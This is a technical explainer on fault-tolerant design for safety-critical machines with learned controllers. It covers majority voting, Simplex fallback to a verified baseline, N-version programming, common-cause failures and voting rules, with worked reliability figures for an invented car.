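# Redundant learned controllers: voting, failover thresholds and fallback to a conservative baseline

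## The parts of the system and how they fail

A controller is a program or device that keeps a physical process where its operators want it, for example by holding a car in its lane or a reactor at a set temperature. Some safety-critical machines run several controllers for the same job at once, at least one of them a model trained on data, so that the machine can keep working if one fails. A simple, cautious controller serves as a backup in case the trained ones fail together. The designer must decide how to combine the controllers' commands and when to hand control to the simple one, a handover called failover.

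### The control loop and the learned controller

A feedback controller works in a cycle. Sensors measure the state of the process being controlled, called the plant. The controller compares that state with a target and computes a command, actuators carry it out, the plant responds, and the sensors measure again. A digital controller repeats the cycle at a fixed interval, the control period, and holds its command constant in between. For example, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a sidewalk robot whose state is described by two numbers, the sideways distance from its path and the error in its heading. The controller sets a forward speed and a turn rate every 0.05 s (20 Hz). A loop like this corrects small errors because the effect of a poor command shows up in the next measurement.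 But in a run of bad commands, each one moves the plant, and the next correction has to start from a worse position.

An engineer writes a classical controller as a formula that turns measurements into commands, and can often prove that the control loop returns to its target from a stated range of starting points. A learned controller gets its rule from training on data, and nobody has fully verified that rule. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) describes a small remote-controlled car driven by such a controller. A neural network turned the camera image into a steering value, with no separate stages for finding the lane, locating the car and planning a path, so the designer did not have to describe in code what a lane looks like.

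A learned controller also lacks most of what a verifier would work on. Ramakrishna and colleagues gave three obstacles: testers cannot cover a black box thoroughly, verification tools struggle with the size and non-linearity of the networks, and the networks perform well only on inputs that resemble their training data. Tools have improved since 2019, but Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, still judge that formal verification does not scale to the large networks in modern driving software, and they expect rare failures on unusual inputs to remain. Specification is also difficult. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements concern objects, distances and events over time, while the network's input consists of pixels. A proof about pixels is therefore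 useful only if someone can connect it to a requirement about the road.

### Five parts and an invented car

A system of this kind has five parts. Several redundant learned controllers each compute a command from the current measurements. A voter reduces those commands to one by majority, median or a similar rule, though some designs blend them in a weighted average instead. A monitor scores how unreliable a controller or its output has become. A decision module compares that score, or the state of the plant, with a limit and chooses which controller to use. A simple, conservative baseline controller takes over when the learned controllers can no longer be relied on.

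Papers often call the learned controller the "advanced" or "high-performance" controller and the baseline the "safety" or "high-assurance" controller. Many designs build the monitor into the decision module. Zheng and colleagues describe the arrangement as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller proposes commands but has authority to move the machine only while the monitored conditions hold.

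The worked numbers that follow use an invented car. Its figures are round ones chosen for the arithmetic, and no test produced them.

| Item | Value in the invented car |
|---|---|
| Speed | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| Learned controllers | three, for steering, each running at 20 Hz |
| Voter | applies the median of the three steering commands |
| Lateral margin | 0.6 m of sideways movement before the car leaves its lane |
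| Baseline | a lane keeper that reads a separate sensor |
| Baseline braking | 4 m/s² |
| Baseline steering | up to 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration |

The car covers one metre in each control period. From 20 m/s, the baseline needs 5 s and 50 m to stop it.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. Bansal and colleagues use the standard definition of a fault, "the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". An error is a wrong value or state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the error reaches the output and the component no longer does its job. If a memory cell in one of the car's computers flips, the flipped cell is the fault, the wrong lane position that the network then computes is the error, and the wrong steering command is the failure of that controller. For the car as a whole, the controller's failure is only a fault, and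 the median is used to prevent it from causing an error.

If a learned controller's training data contained no roadworks with two sets of lane markings, every copy of the network is released with a fault that causes no error until such a road appears.

Controllers fail in several ways, some much easier to detect from outside the controller than others. Silence is the easiest to detect, because a command should arrive every 50 ms and a timer can flag a missing one. Lateness is slightly harder, because a late command may have been correct for an earlier state and looks normal without a time stamp. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, discussed a related failure, in which a faulty program uses more processor time than planned and delays everything else on the machine, including the safety software. They proposed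 either counting the processor cycles each program uses or giving the safety software a higher priority than the programs it guards.

A stuck value is a command that stops changing. A stuck steering command is obvious immediately on a bend, but it can go undetected for a long time on a straight road, where the correct command hardly changes either. The monitor can detect it there by checking whether the output still has the small jitter that sensor noise normally causes.

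Plausible wrong values are harder to detect. Jäger and colleagues injected a fault that reversed the sign of the turn rate, so the robot turned left when it should have turned right. The reversed command is within the same limits as the correct one, so a range check passes it. A monitor can catch it only by comparing it with another controller's command or by predicting where it will take the robot.

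Some comparisons miss slow drift. If one controller's estimate of the lane centre drifts sideways by 5 cm per second, it moves only 2.5 mm between samples, which is well within ordinary noise. A car that followed the estimate would still use up its 0.6 m margin in 12 s. Taking the median of the three controllers protects the car as long as the other two don't drift. But if all three read the same camera and its mount is working loose, they drift together and continue to agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault.

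Wrong output on unfamiliar input is the failure most particular to learned controllers. A steering network returns a number for every image, including images unlike anything in its training data, and a wrong number can look the same as a good one. It may be steady, on time and within limits. Three networks trained on similar data may even give similar wrong answers. Of the failures described here, this one and shared drift are the hardest to see from outside, because the usual evidence of trouble is disagreement between controllers and neither necessarily produces any.

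### Fail-safe and fail-operational

What a machine should do after a failure depends on whether it can reach a safe state. Sha and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one that fails without causing damage. A machine tool that stops when its controller fails is usually fail-safe. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a failure, as an aircraft must because it cannot stop in mid-air. Graceful degradation falls between full function and a halt, with the machine staying safe but losing performance in proportion to what has failed.

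In the invented car, fail-safe and fail-operational behaviour overlap. The car's safe state is standing still, at least if the traffic behind can stop too, but braking from 20 m/s takes 5 s, and something must keep the car in its lane during that time. It can therefore fail safe only if its baseline is fully operational for those 5 s, using a sensor that the original failure has not affected. If a single learned controller fails, the median of the three outputs lets the car drive on as before, which is fail-operational behaviour. Zheng and colleagues list other baselines for other machines, including a safe hover, an abort mode and operation at restricted speed.

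### Masking by majority

The voter comes from an older tradition than the baseline. John von Neumann described how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts in a 1956 paper, and Lyons and Vanderkulk turned the idea into a design for computers in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962). Three identical modules receive the same input, and a circuit, which von Neumann had called a "majority organ", passes on whatever at least two of them output. If one module fails, the two working ones outvote it, so the failure doesn't reach the rest of the machine and nobody has to find out which module is broken.

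Lyons and Vanderkulk considered space and military computers, which they assumed would typically need 95 percent reliability over about a hundred hours. Computers at the time ran for about a hundred hours on average before failing, and they estimated that without redundancy every component would need a twenty-fold improvement. Voting on the outputs of whole computers would not meet this requirement, so they proposed splitting the computer into modules, triplicating each module and voting at every junction. They also triplicated the voting circuits so that a single broken voter could not bring the machine down. With voting circuits that were 99.9 percent reliable, a computer split into about 67 modules would reach the target and be about 3.2 times the size of the original.

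The calculation assumes that modules fail independently, and it shows no gain when each module is less than 50 percent reliable. Lyons and Vanderkulk stated both conditions. Independence was a fair approximation for worn-out components in 1962, but it is a poor one for three copies of the same program. Sha and colleagues noted in 1995 that replication gives no defence against a design error, since every copy repeats it. They also described what they called the upgrade paradox. An engineer who installs a better program on one of three computers gains nothing, because the other two outvote it, but if the engineer installs it on two and it contains a bug, the system fails.

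### Switching to something simpler

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a verified baseline and a decision module. Factories were keeping outdated control software because people were afraid to change it, and Sha and colleagues wanted to make upgrades possible without stopping the plant, even if the new controller failed. The design relies on analytic redundancy, which means that two components may behave differently as long as both satisfy the same requirements. For example, an airliner's oxygen masks are less comfortable than its pressurised cabin, but both keep the passengers alive.

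In the basic form, the unverified controller runs the plant. At each control period, the decision module checks whether that controller's command would take the plant out of the recoverable set, the states from which the baseline can still keep it safe. If so, the baseline takes over. Only the baseline and the decision module need verification. Ramakrishna and colleagues write the scheme as a weighted sum of the two commands, where the unverified controller has weight 1 and the baseline 0 until the switch swaps them. They note that running the baseline all the time is a trivial solution. It is safe but wastes the better controller, so the difficulty is switching early enough to stay safe without giving up too much of the better controller's performance.

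The 1995 report describes two demonstrations. In the first, audience members rewrote the program balancing an inverted pendulum while it ran, inserting whatever bugs they liked, and the control did not get worse. The second combined the two traditions. One computer controlled the plant while two others checked whether the plant and the commands stayed within an agreed set of constraints, not whether their three outputs matched. Once a violation became detectable, a majority of the three could remove the controlling computer within twice the longest sampling period, which would be 0.1 s at 20 Hz.

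Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) introduced the design to control engineers in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, using a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing as the example. Sha (2001) generalised the argument in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) reads that paper as describing a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The Boeing 777 had by then combined both traditions, with heavily replicated hardware and two different flight controllers in software, a sophisticated one for normal use and a secondary one.

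Simplex has a limit that its early uses made easy to overlook. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha observe in *RSimplex* that it handles software failures, while a physical failure changes the plant itself. If the example car bursts a tyre, the baseline may no longer have its guaranteed 2 m/s² of steering, and the proof that relied on that guarantee no longer applies to the damaged car.

### Simplex around learned components

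The Simplex architecture allows for an untrusted upgrade, and a learned controller fits that role because it performs well and changes often, but nobody can verify it. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, say the appeal of this design is separation, because the safety case applies to the gate between controller and actuator, so developers can retrain or replace the model without repeating the argument.

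Their draft also shows how easily a designer can lose it. Suppose a gate tests each proposed command and wrongly admits 5 percent of unsafe ones. If the controller can keep proposing until a command passes, and every proposal is unsafe, the chance that one gets through rises to 40 percent after ten attempts and 92 percent after fifty, provided the gate's errors are independent. Under the same assumptions, if the decision module in the invented car tried the three learned commands in turn and applied the first to pass, it would have a 14 percent chance of applying an unsafe command. Wan and colleagues prove that the gate must instead limit the probability that the whole set of commands it would admit contains an unsafe one. The closed-loop guarantee also requires a sound fallback and no other route from the model to the actuators.

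Jäger and colleagues tested the architecture on a physical robot, with a limit of 1 m on sideways error. Their decision module first looked one control period ahead. In 4,000 simulated runs with the reversed-turn fault, using the same equations as the safety analysis, the sideways error never exceeded 0.982 m. On the physical robot, the one-period check failed in every configuration, with largest errors between 5.4 and 11.4 m. The simulated result was correct for the equations, but these left out effects such as wheel slip, and a guarantee of this kind depends on the accuracy of the plant model. Looking 15 periods (0.75 s) ahead brought the largest error on the robot below 0.69 m. They then used the decision module to guard a controller trained by behavioural cloning (imitating recorded driving).

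Other work from 2026 applies the same pattern beyond steering and speed. Bansal, Sha and colleagues use it for perception, where a verifiable laser-based obstacle detector checks the learned one. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) applies it to AI-run telecommunications networks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to high-level commands and checks whether the vehicle could still complete its mission afterwards. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations, learned agents make proposals, validated solvers serve as the verified tier, and a rules engine decides between them.

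Most of these designs guard one learned component and do not vote among several. Voting alone may not be enough. Bansal and colleagues say that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated and design-level faults, which they regard as common in learned components. Nuclear engineers have had the same problem with ordinary software. According to the operating experience cited in *GURU*, the main common-cause concern in digital instrumentation is systematic faults present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to make the copies different.

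## How many controllers to run and how different they must be

A system with one controller has nothing to compare a plausible command against. A second controller exposes some errors. If the two steering commands differ by more than ordinary noise, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, so the safe response is to hand over to the baseline. A third controller lets the system outvote one wrong command and keep running. To mask f simultaneous failures by majority vote, a system needs 2f + 1 controllers, so three cover one failure and five cover two.

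A system with two controllers can detect an error when they disagree, but it can't tell which one is wrong. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) measured how often two networks disagreed when reading handwritten digits. They paired a fully connected network, which misread 1.6 percent of 10,000 test images, with a convolutional network that misread 0.42 percent. The two gave the same wrong answer for only 0.19 percent of the images, but they disagreed on another 1.58 percent. The convolutional network was right in about 85 percent of those disagreements. A car with two controllers would fail over at every disagreement, even though one of them would usually still be working correctly.

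### The gain from a majority vote

Let r be the probability that one controller works correctly through some stretch of operation, such as one journey, and suppose that three controllers fail independently. All three work with probability r³. Exactly two work with probability 3r²(1 − r), because any one of the three may be the one that fails. The majority is right in both cases, so the reliability of the vote is

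R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

Subtracting the reliability of a single controller gives

R − r = r(1 − r)(2r − 1).

The first two factors are positive whenever r is between 0 and 1, so the sign depends on 2r − 1. Voting helps if r is above 0.5, makes no difference at 0.5 and hurts below it. With r = 0.4, for example, R is 0.352, so the majority is wrong more often than a single controller.

If each controller in the invented car has r = 0.99, then R = 0.9997. The probability of failure falls from 0.01 to about 0.0003, a factor of 34. Five controllers would reduce it to about 0.00001.

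The formula assumes a perfect voter and counts any two controller failures as a system failure. The second assumption is slightly pessimistic for a median voter, since two controllers may err in opposite directions and leave the healthy controller's command in the middle. The formula also assumes that controllers fail independently, which matters far more than the other two assumptions.

### A small common cause removes most of the gain

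Suppose that a tenth of each controller's failures have a common cause, such as mud on a camera that all three controllers read. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. Of the 0.01 probability of failure, 0.001 now belongs to events that defeat all three controllers at once, and 0.009 belongs to failures that each controller has on its own. The vote fails with probability

0.001 + 3(0.009)² − 2(0.009)³ ≈ 0.0012.

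That is four times the figure for independent controllers, and about four fifths of it comes from the common cause. The table gives the results for other shares and for five controllers.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Failure probability, three controllers | Failure probability, five controllers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00030 | 0.00001 |
| 5 percent | 0.00077 | 0.00051 |
| 10 percent | 0.00124 | 0.00101 |
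| 50 percent | 0.00507 | 0.00500 |

When 10 percent of failures have a common cause, adding controllers cannot bring the failure probability below 0.001. Going from three controllers to five lowers it from 0.0012 to 0.0010, while keeping three and halving the common-cause share lowers it to 0.0008. A designer who already has three controllers should therefore usually spend the next part of the budget on making them more different from each other.

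### Identical units and separately written programs

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, shows how a common cause can defeat redundancy. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's attitude and motion, one active and the other running alongside as a standby. Both had identical hardware and software. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software carried over from Ariane 4, which failed when converting a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number didn't fit and the active unit shut down. The standby had shut down for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung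 the engine nozzles to full deflection.

The standby could cover a random hardware fault but not a design error that both copies shared. One remedy is to have different people write each version from the same specification, a method called N-version programming.

Knight and Leveson tested this remedy in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the design and repeats it. In the original experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote, without communicating, a Pascal program to decide from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to be admitted. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random cases, counting a failure whenever any of 241 output bits differed from a reference program's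 output. The versions were individually very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, far more than their separate failure rates would predict.

### Why hard inputs defeat many versions

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation a year earlier. Its central idea, according to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), is test-case difficulty: separate teams tend to find the same inputs hard, even if they make different mistakes.

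Let θ(x) be the probability that a program from a given development process fails on input x. Two programs written separately by that process both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

mean(θ²) = (mean θ)² + variance(θ).

If failures were independent, there would be only the first term. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. So when some inputs are harder than others, two programs from one process fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts, even if the programmers never spoke to each other.

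Suppose that 99 percent of the invented car's journeys are easy, and each controller fails on them with probability 0.001. The other 1 percent pass through confusing roadworks, where each controller fails with probability 0.9. The average failure probability is still 0.01. On the easy journeys the vote fails about three times in a million. On the roadworks journeys r is only 0.1, so voting raises the failure probability from 0.9 to 0.972. Overall the vote fails with probability 0.0097, which is hardly better than one controller. The rule about r = 0.5 therefore applies separately to each kind of situation, even when the average is good.

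Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by different processes. The variance then becomes a covariance between the two difficulty functions, which can be negative. If versions from one process fail mainly where versions from the other succeed, the pair can fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Almeida and colleagues looked for this in programs for three contest problems. People wrote some of the programs before language models were common, and 14 language models generated the others. A pair counted as failing only if both programs failed on the same test. For one problem, which asks whether one number divides the factorial of another, they compared pools whose programs failed with an average probability of 0.00001. Pairing two human programs reduced the failure probability by a factor of 212, pairing two generated programs by 119, and pairing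 one of each by 407. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been 100,000. For another problem, some mixed pairs did better than independence would predict. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining fault can dominate the figures at such low failure rates, so the ranking deserves more weight than the exact factors.

### Dependent versions can still be worth having

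*N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (Hatton, 1997) argues that voting can be worthwhile even when versions fail together. It compares voting with other ways of spending the same effort, especially writing a single program more carefully. By that standard, voting still does well for the car with a 10 percent common-cause share, since three controllers cut its failure probability by a factor of eight.

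The repeat of the 1986 experiment supports both sides. Ron and colleagues replaced the students with coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 admission tests. On a million random inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Much of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many programs tested the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that encloses them. Programs from several agents, in all three languages, contained this mistake.

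Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Voting easily overrides the errors of one unusually bad program, but not a mistake that two of the three members share.

The average program is a fairly weak baseline, however. In the same experiment, 27 of the 48 programs had no failures, so a designer who could have picked one of those in advance would have gained nothing from voting. The practical argument for voting is that designers usually can't tell beforehand which programs are good.

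### What learned models share

Separately trained models have more in common than separately written programs. They share gaps in their training data and faults in their sensors, and they often have similar network designs, which tend to pick up similar cues from an image. Each of these similarities raises the share of failures with a common cause and, in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, makes the same inputs hard for all the models.

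Running several trained models on one task and combining their outputs is called N-version machine learning. Researchers in this field measure diversity by which inputs the models get wrong, since two networks can differ greatly internally and still make the same errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, use two such measures for networks that find vehicles and other objects in camera images. Coverage is the share of detections that at least one model gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. The share that a voting rule gets right can't exceed coverage, because no rule can recover an answer that none of the models gave, and it can't fall below certainty.

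Two kinds of diversity raised coverage in a driving simulator, where a single detector had a coverage of 0.806. Feeding that detector images from five cameras, mounted 30 cm apart, raised coverage to 0.903. Running five different detectors on the image from one camera raised it to 0.956, and two different detectors were enough to reach 0.904. Similar designs added less, with three detectors from the YOLO family reaching 0.869. Replacing two of those three with other designs raised coverage to 0.943.

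The comparison is somewhat biased against the cameras, since Nagao and Machida scored each one on the objects visible from the centre. It also provides little evidence about different kinds of sensor, because all five cameras were alike and viewed the road from almost the same place.

High coverage does not guarantee an accurate vote. In Nagao and Machida's tests, the best single detector scored 0.588 on mean average precision, the usual accuracy measure for detectors. With four detectors, keeping every object found by at least half of them raised the score to 0.609. Adding the fifth and weakest detector increased coverage but lowered the score to 0.559, below that of the best single detector.

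### How much of the expected gain voting delivers

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, propose a measure that includes the vote. Redundancy effectiveness is the gain that voting actually delivers, divided by the gain it would deliver if failures were independent:

effectiveness = (R_observed − r_average) / (R_independent − r_average).

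A value of 1 means that the versions behave as if they were independent, and a value of 0 means that voting adds nothing.

They applied it to programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88. Voting raised it to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five, an effectiveness of 0.43 and 0.44. When all the programs came from one model, effectiveness was 0.27 with three programs and 0.24 with five. Changing the programming language mattered less than changing the model, and rewording the prompt hardly mattered. The most complementary pair of models reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs. But no combination did better than the strongest single model, which had a reliability of 0.98.

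In the same work, failures overlapped more on inputs at the edge of the permitted range than on ordinary ones, so a test on ordinary inputs is likely to overstate diversity. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most of the programs contained the same mistake. Programs that fail on different tests may therefore fail together on some new input.

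The measure can also be used to check the car's figures, which assume a common-cause share of 10 percent. That share gives the three controllers an effectiveness of about 0.90. If they reached only the 0.43 found for generated code, their failure probability would fall from 0.01 to 0.0058, equivalent to a common-cause share of almost 60 percent. At 0.27, the value for programs from one model, it would fall only to 0.0074. A designer who assumes 10 percent for three networks trained on the same recordings is optimistic unless tests on those networks support the figure.

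All of these measurements come from digit classifiers, object detectors or generated code, not from learned controllers steering a machine. The closest work is a 2018 design by Wu and colleagues, which combined the steering angles from three neural networks and gave more weight to the more accurate networks.

Voting may work better or worse for controllers than for classifiers. A steering command can be slightly wrong and still safe, and errors to the left and right can cancel out, so voting tolerates errors better than it does with labels. But controllers act in a loop. One bad stretch of commands can put the car at an angle that appears in none of the controllers' training data, and then all three face an unfamiliar input together. Only a test with the controllers in the loop can show which effect is larger. The test needs a definition of failure that suits control, such as a command that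 would take the car out of its lane if applied for half a second.

### When one altered input misleads several models

An adversarial input is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model err. The attacker computes which small change to each pixel pushes the model's output furthest in the wrong direction, then applies all the changes at once. The altered input often fools other models that the attacker never examined. Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 by training a substitute for a model they could only query, then fooling the original with images that fooled the substitute.

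The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task on similar data rely on many of the same features, including faint patterns that people don't notice. Their decision boundaries then run in similar directions, so a change that moves an image across one model's boundary often moves it across the others. An attacker who knows that a system votes can search for a change that misleads a majority of the models at once. In the calculation above, such an attack is a deliberate common cause of failure, and a failure rate measured on ordinary roads gives no estimate of how often it will occur.

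Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, tested whether using different network designs protects against attacks. They trained three image classifiers of different designs on the same photographs of German traffic signs and attacked them with two methods. A simple one-step attack lowered each network's accuracy by only one or two percentage points. A stronger attack, which repeats the step ten times, lowered accuracy from between 94 and 98 percent to between 47 and 57 percent. A majority vote still got 62 percent right, 5 points better than the best single network. With larger changes to the images, the advantage grew to 10 points. On a second set of signs, from Arabic-speaking countries, the vote was 1 to 2 points worse than the best network.

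Gao and colleagues base their claim of a clear success for redundancy on a comparison between the vote and the weakest of the three networks. The evidence that the vote beats the strongest network is mixed. Accuracy also doesn't measure how many mistakes were dangerous, such as reading a low speed limit as a high one. Gao and colleagues counted these too, and under the strong attack on the German signs, the best network made 118 and the majority vote made 338. When all three networks disagreed, the system used the weakest network's answer, which probably accounts for part of the increase. Weighting the votes by confidence and safety record reduced the number to 48, so how the system combines the outputs matters a good deal here.

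It is unclear from the experiment's description of the attacks which of the three networks the altered images were computed against, so the figures can't be used to determine how much of the damage spread from one network to another. The attacker also did not target the vote itself. Different designs seem to make an attack somewhat harder, but a safety case should not rely on two camera networks resisting an attack that has defeated a third.

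### What to make different first

A budget rarely allows every controller to differ in every respect. A reasonable order is to vary the sensor first, then the method, the training data and finally the hardware. This order starts with the causes of failure that affect every controller and that nothing later in the chain can correct. It is a judgement drawn from separate pieces of evidence, since none of the experiments described here varied all four in one machine.

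If three controllers share one camera and low sun blinds it, the lane is missing from the image, and no difference in network design or training can recover it. An altered road marking also appears in the input to all three. A radar or laser scanner works on a different physical principle from a camera, so sun, mud and paint affect it differently. The laser-based checker in Synergistic Simplex also uses a different method from the learned detector it checks.

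Giving only one of three controllers a different sensor does not protect a vote against failure of the sensor the other two share. If two of the car's controllers share a camera and the third uses a laser scanner, a blinded camera produces two similar wrong commands, which outvote the right one. The designer can either give each controller its own kind of sensor or use the laser-based controller as a check, so that a lasting disagreement with it triggers a failover instead of a vote.

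Method comes second because it had the largest measured effect once the sensor was fixed. Two detectors of different design gave as much coverage as five cameras with the same detector, and changing the model had a far larger effect on generated programs than changing the language or the prompt. Pairing a network with a classical controller that follows an explicit formula is a bigger change than swapping one network for another. The two are less likely to perform poorly on the same roads, and Littlewood and Miller's covariance becomes small or negative under that condition.

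Training controllers on different data can remove a gap they share, such as the missing roadworks, but only if the new data covers other situations. Dividing one collection among the controllers gains little. Doran and Reif split their training images in half, trained the same convolutional design on each half and added the outputs. The pair read 99.57 percent of the digits correctly, while one network trained on all the images read 99.58 percent. It is usually better to give each controller the full common collection plus recordings from places and seasons the others have not seen.

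Hardware is the last thing to diversify because plain duplication already deals with most of its faults. Memory errors and worn-out parts strike identical computers at different times. The computers should be separate and have their own power supplies, but they need not be of different makes until the larger common causes of failure are under control. The main exception is a design flaw in a processor, which identical computers would share. Running identical networks on identical computers catches random hardware faults but little else. When Doran and Reif showed one trained network the same image 10,000 times, it gave the same output each time, so a second copy would have repeated any mistake.

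## Combining the controllers' outputs by voting or weighting

The voter's rule determines which failures the redundancy masks. Two controllers can pick the same action from a short list, but they will almost never output exactly the same number for something like a steering angle, so the two kinds of output need different rules.

### Voting on a list of actions

If the car's three controllers choose among actions such as keeping the lane, braking and changing lane, a majority vote may have no winner. Gao and colleagues' rule for traffic signs gives no output if no answer has more than half of the votes. The designer must decide what the machine does when there is no winner, and if it has a baseline, the natural choice is to fail over to it.

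Rank voting uses each controller's ranking of all the actions, rather than only the top one. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) defines it for learners that estimate a value for every available action. With n actions, each learner gives n − 1 points to the action with its highest estimate, n − 2 to the next and so on down to 0, and the action with the most points is chosen. Ranking prevents a learner that happens to use larger numbers from dominating the others, as it would if the value estimates were added together.

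Rank voting can settle a three-way split. Suppose one controller prefers keeping the lane, then braking, then changing lane. Another prefers changing lane, then braking, then keeping the lane, and the third prefers braking, then keeping the lane, then changing lane. No action has a majority of first choices. If a first choice earns 2 points and a second choice earns 1, braking gets 4 points, keeping the lane 3 and changing lane 2, so the car brakes.

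The same property gives a faulty controller more influence. Suppose there are four actions, and two healthy controllers rank keeping the lane first and braking second, giving 6 points to keeping the lane and 4 to braking. A faulty controller that ranks braking first and keeping the lane last adds 3 points to braking and none to keeping the lane. Braking wins by 7 points to 6, whereas a majority vote would have masked the fault and kept the lane.

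Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the two rules on two standard learning tasks, including driving an underpowered car up a hill. Rank voting did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Because they were studying how to learn a task faster rather than how to tolerate a failed controller, their result is no reason to prefer rank voting in a safety system.

Gao and colleagues also define two rules that treat the voters unequally. Weighted voting multiplies each vote by a fixed positive weight, and the weights sum to one. If one model's weight is above a half, it decides every vote and the other models cannot mask its errors. Soft voting adds up the probabilities that the models assign to each answer. If two networks give 55 percent to "clear road" and the third gives 99 percent to "obstacle", the totals are 1.11 for "clear road" and 1.89 for "obstacle", so the third network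 overrules the other two. This is useful if it has seen something they missed, but harmful if it is overconfident. Gao and colleagues warn that a high probability does not always mean a correct answer.

### Voting on a number

For a steering command, the usual choices are the mean, the median, an average of the commands that agree within a tolerance, and a weighted average. Suppose the three controllers command 2.0, 2.4 and 14.0 degrees at the steering wheel, and the third has failed. The mean is 6.1 degrees and the median is 2.4. If the voter counts two commands as agreeing when they differ by at most 1 degree, it averages only the first two and gets 2.2.

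If each degree gives the invented car 0.2 m/s² of sideways acceleration at 20 m/s, and the right command is 2.2 degrees, the mean adds about 0.8 m/s² of unwanted acceleration. Without correction, the car would use up its 0.6 m margin in 1.2 s.

In a control loop, the two healthy controllers would correct some of the error by steering back as the car moved off centre. While the third command stays at 14 degrees, the other two must each reach −3.7 degrees to bring the mean back to 2.2 degrees. If their commands change by 10 degrees for every metre off centre, the car would settle 0.59 m out, which is 1 cm inside the limit and leaves almost no room for overshoot or a gust of wind.

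If one of three controllers fails, the median command lies between the two healthy commands or equals one of them, whatever the failed controller outputs. Its error is therefore no larger than the worse of theirs. A weighted average, like the mean, multiplies each controller's error by its weight, so a large enough error in one controller still causes a large error in the output unless that controller's weight is zero.

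Averaging an agreeing pair smooths out some of the noise that the median passes on, but the designer has to choose how far apart two outputs can be and still count as agreeing. Ordinary noise makes healthy controllers appear to disagree if this tolerance is too narrow, and the average includes a controller that has begun to drift if it is too wide.

Haddad, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzy Ensembles of Reinforcement Learning Policies for Robotic Systems with Varied Parameters*, combined weighting with an agreement threshold. They trained ten controllers for an inverted pendulum, each for a different mass and length. While the pendulum moved, a separate program estimated its actual mass and length, and each controller's weight depended on how close its training conditions were to the estimate. The system also compared the commands in pairs and discarded controllers whose commands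 did not agree within the threshold.

In simulation, this combination swung the pendulum up and balanced it while the pendulum's mass and length changed, whereas a single controller trained on varied pendulums failed. The comparison was probably unfair to the single controller, because the mass appears to have risen to 3 kg and that controller had trained only on masses up to 2.5 kg. Most of the pendulums that the combination could not control were at the edges of the range of masses and lengths. A weighted average of learned controllers therefore still depends on at least one controller having trained under conditions similar to those it faces in use.

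### A tolerance voter under injected faults

*Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) tests a tolerance voter on a simulated airliner flying at 10,000 m and 230 m/s. ROSACE is an open-source model of an autopilot that controls altitude, vertical speed and airspeed. The fault-tolerant extension triples the sensors for five measured quantities and places a voter between each group of three and the controllers. The voters combine measurements rather than commands, and no part of the autopilot is learned.

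For three readings s₁, s₂ and s₃ and a tolerance ε, the voter's output is

- (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3 if all three pairs differ by at most ε, or if all three pairs differ by more than ε
- the midpoint of the agreeing pair if exactly one pair differs by at most ε.

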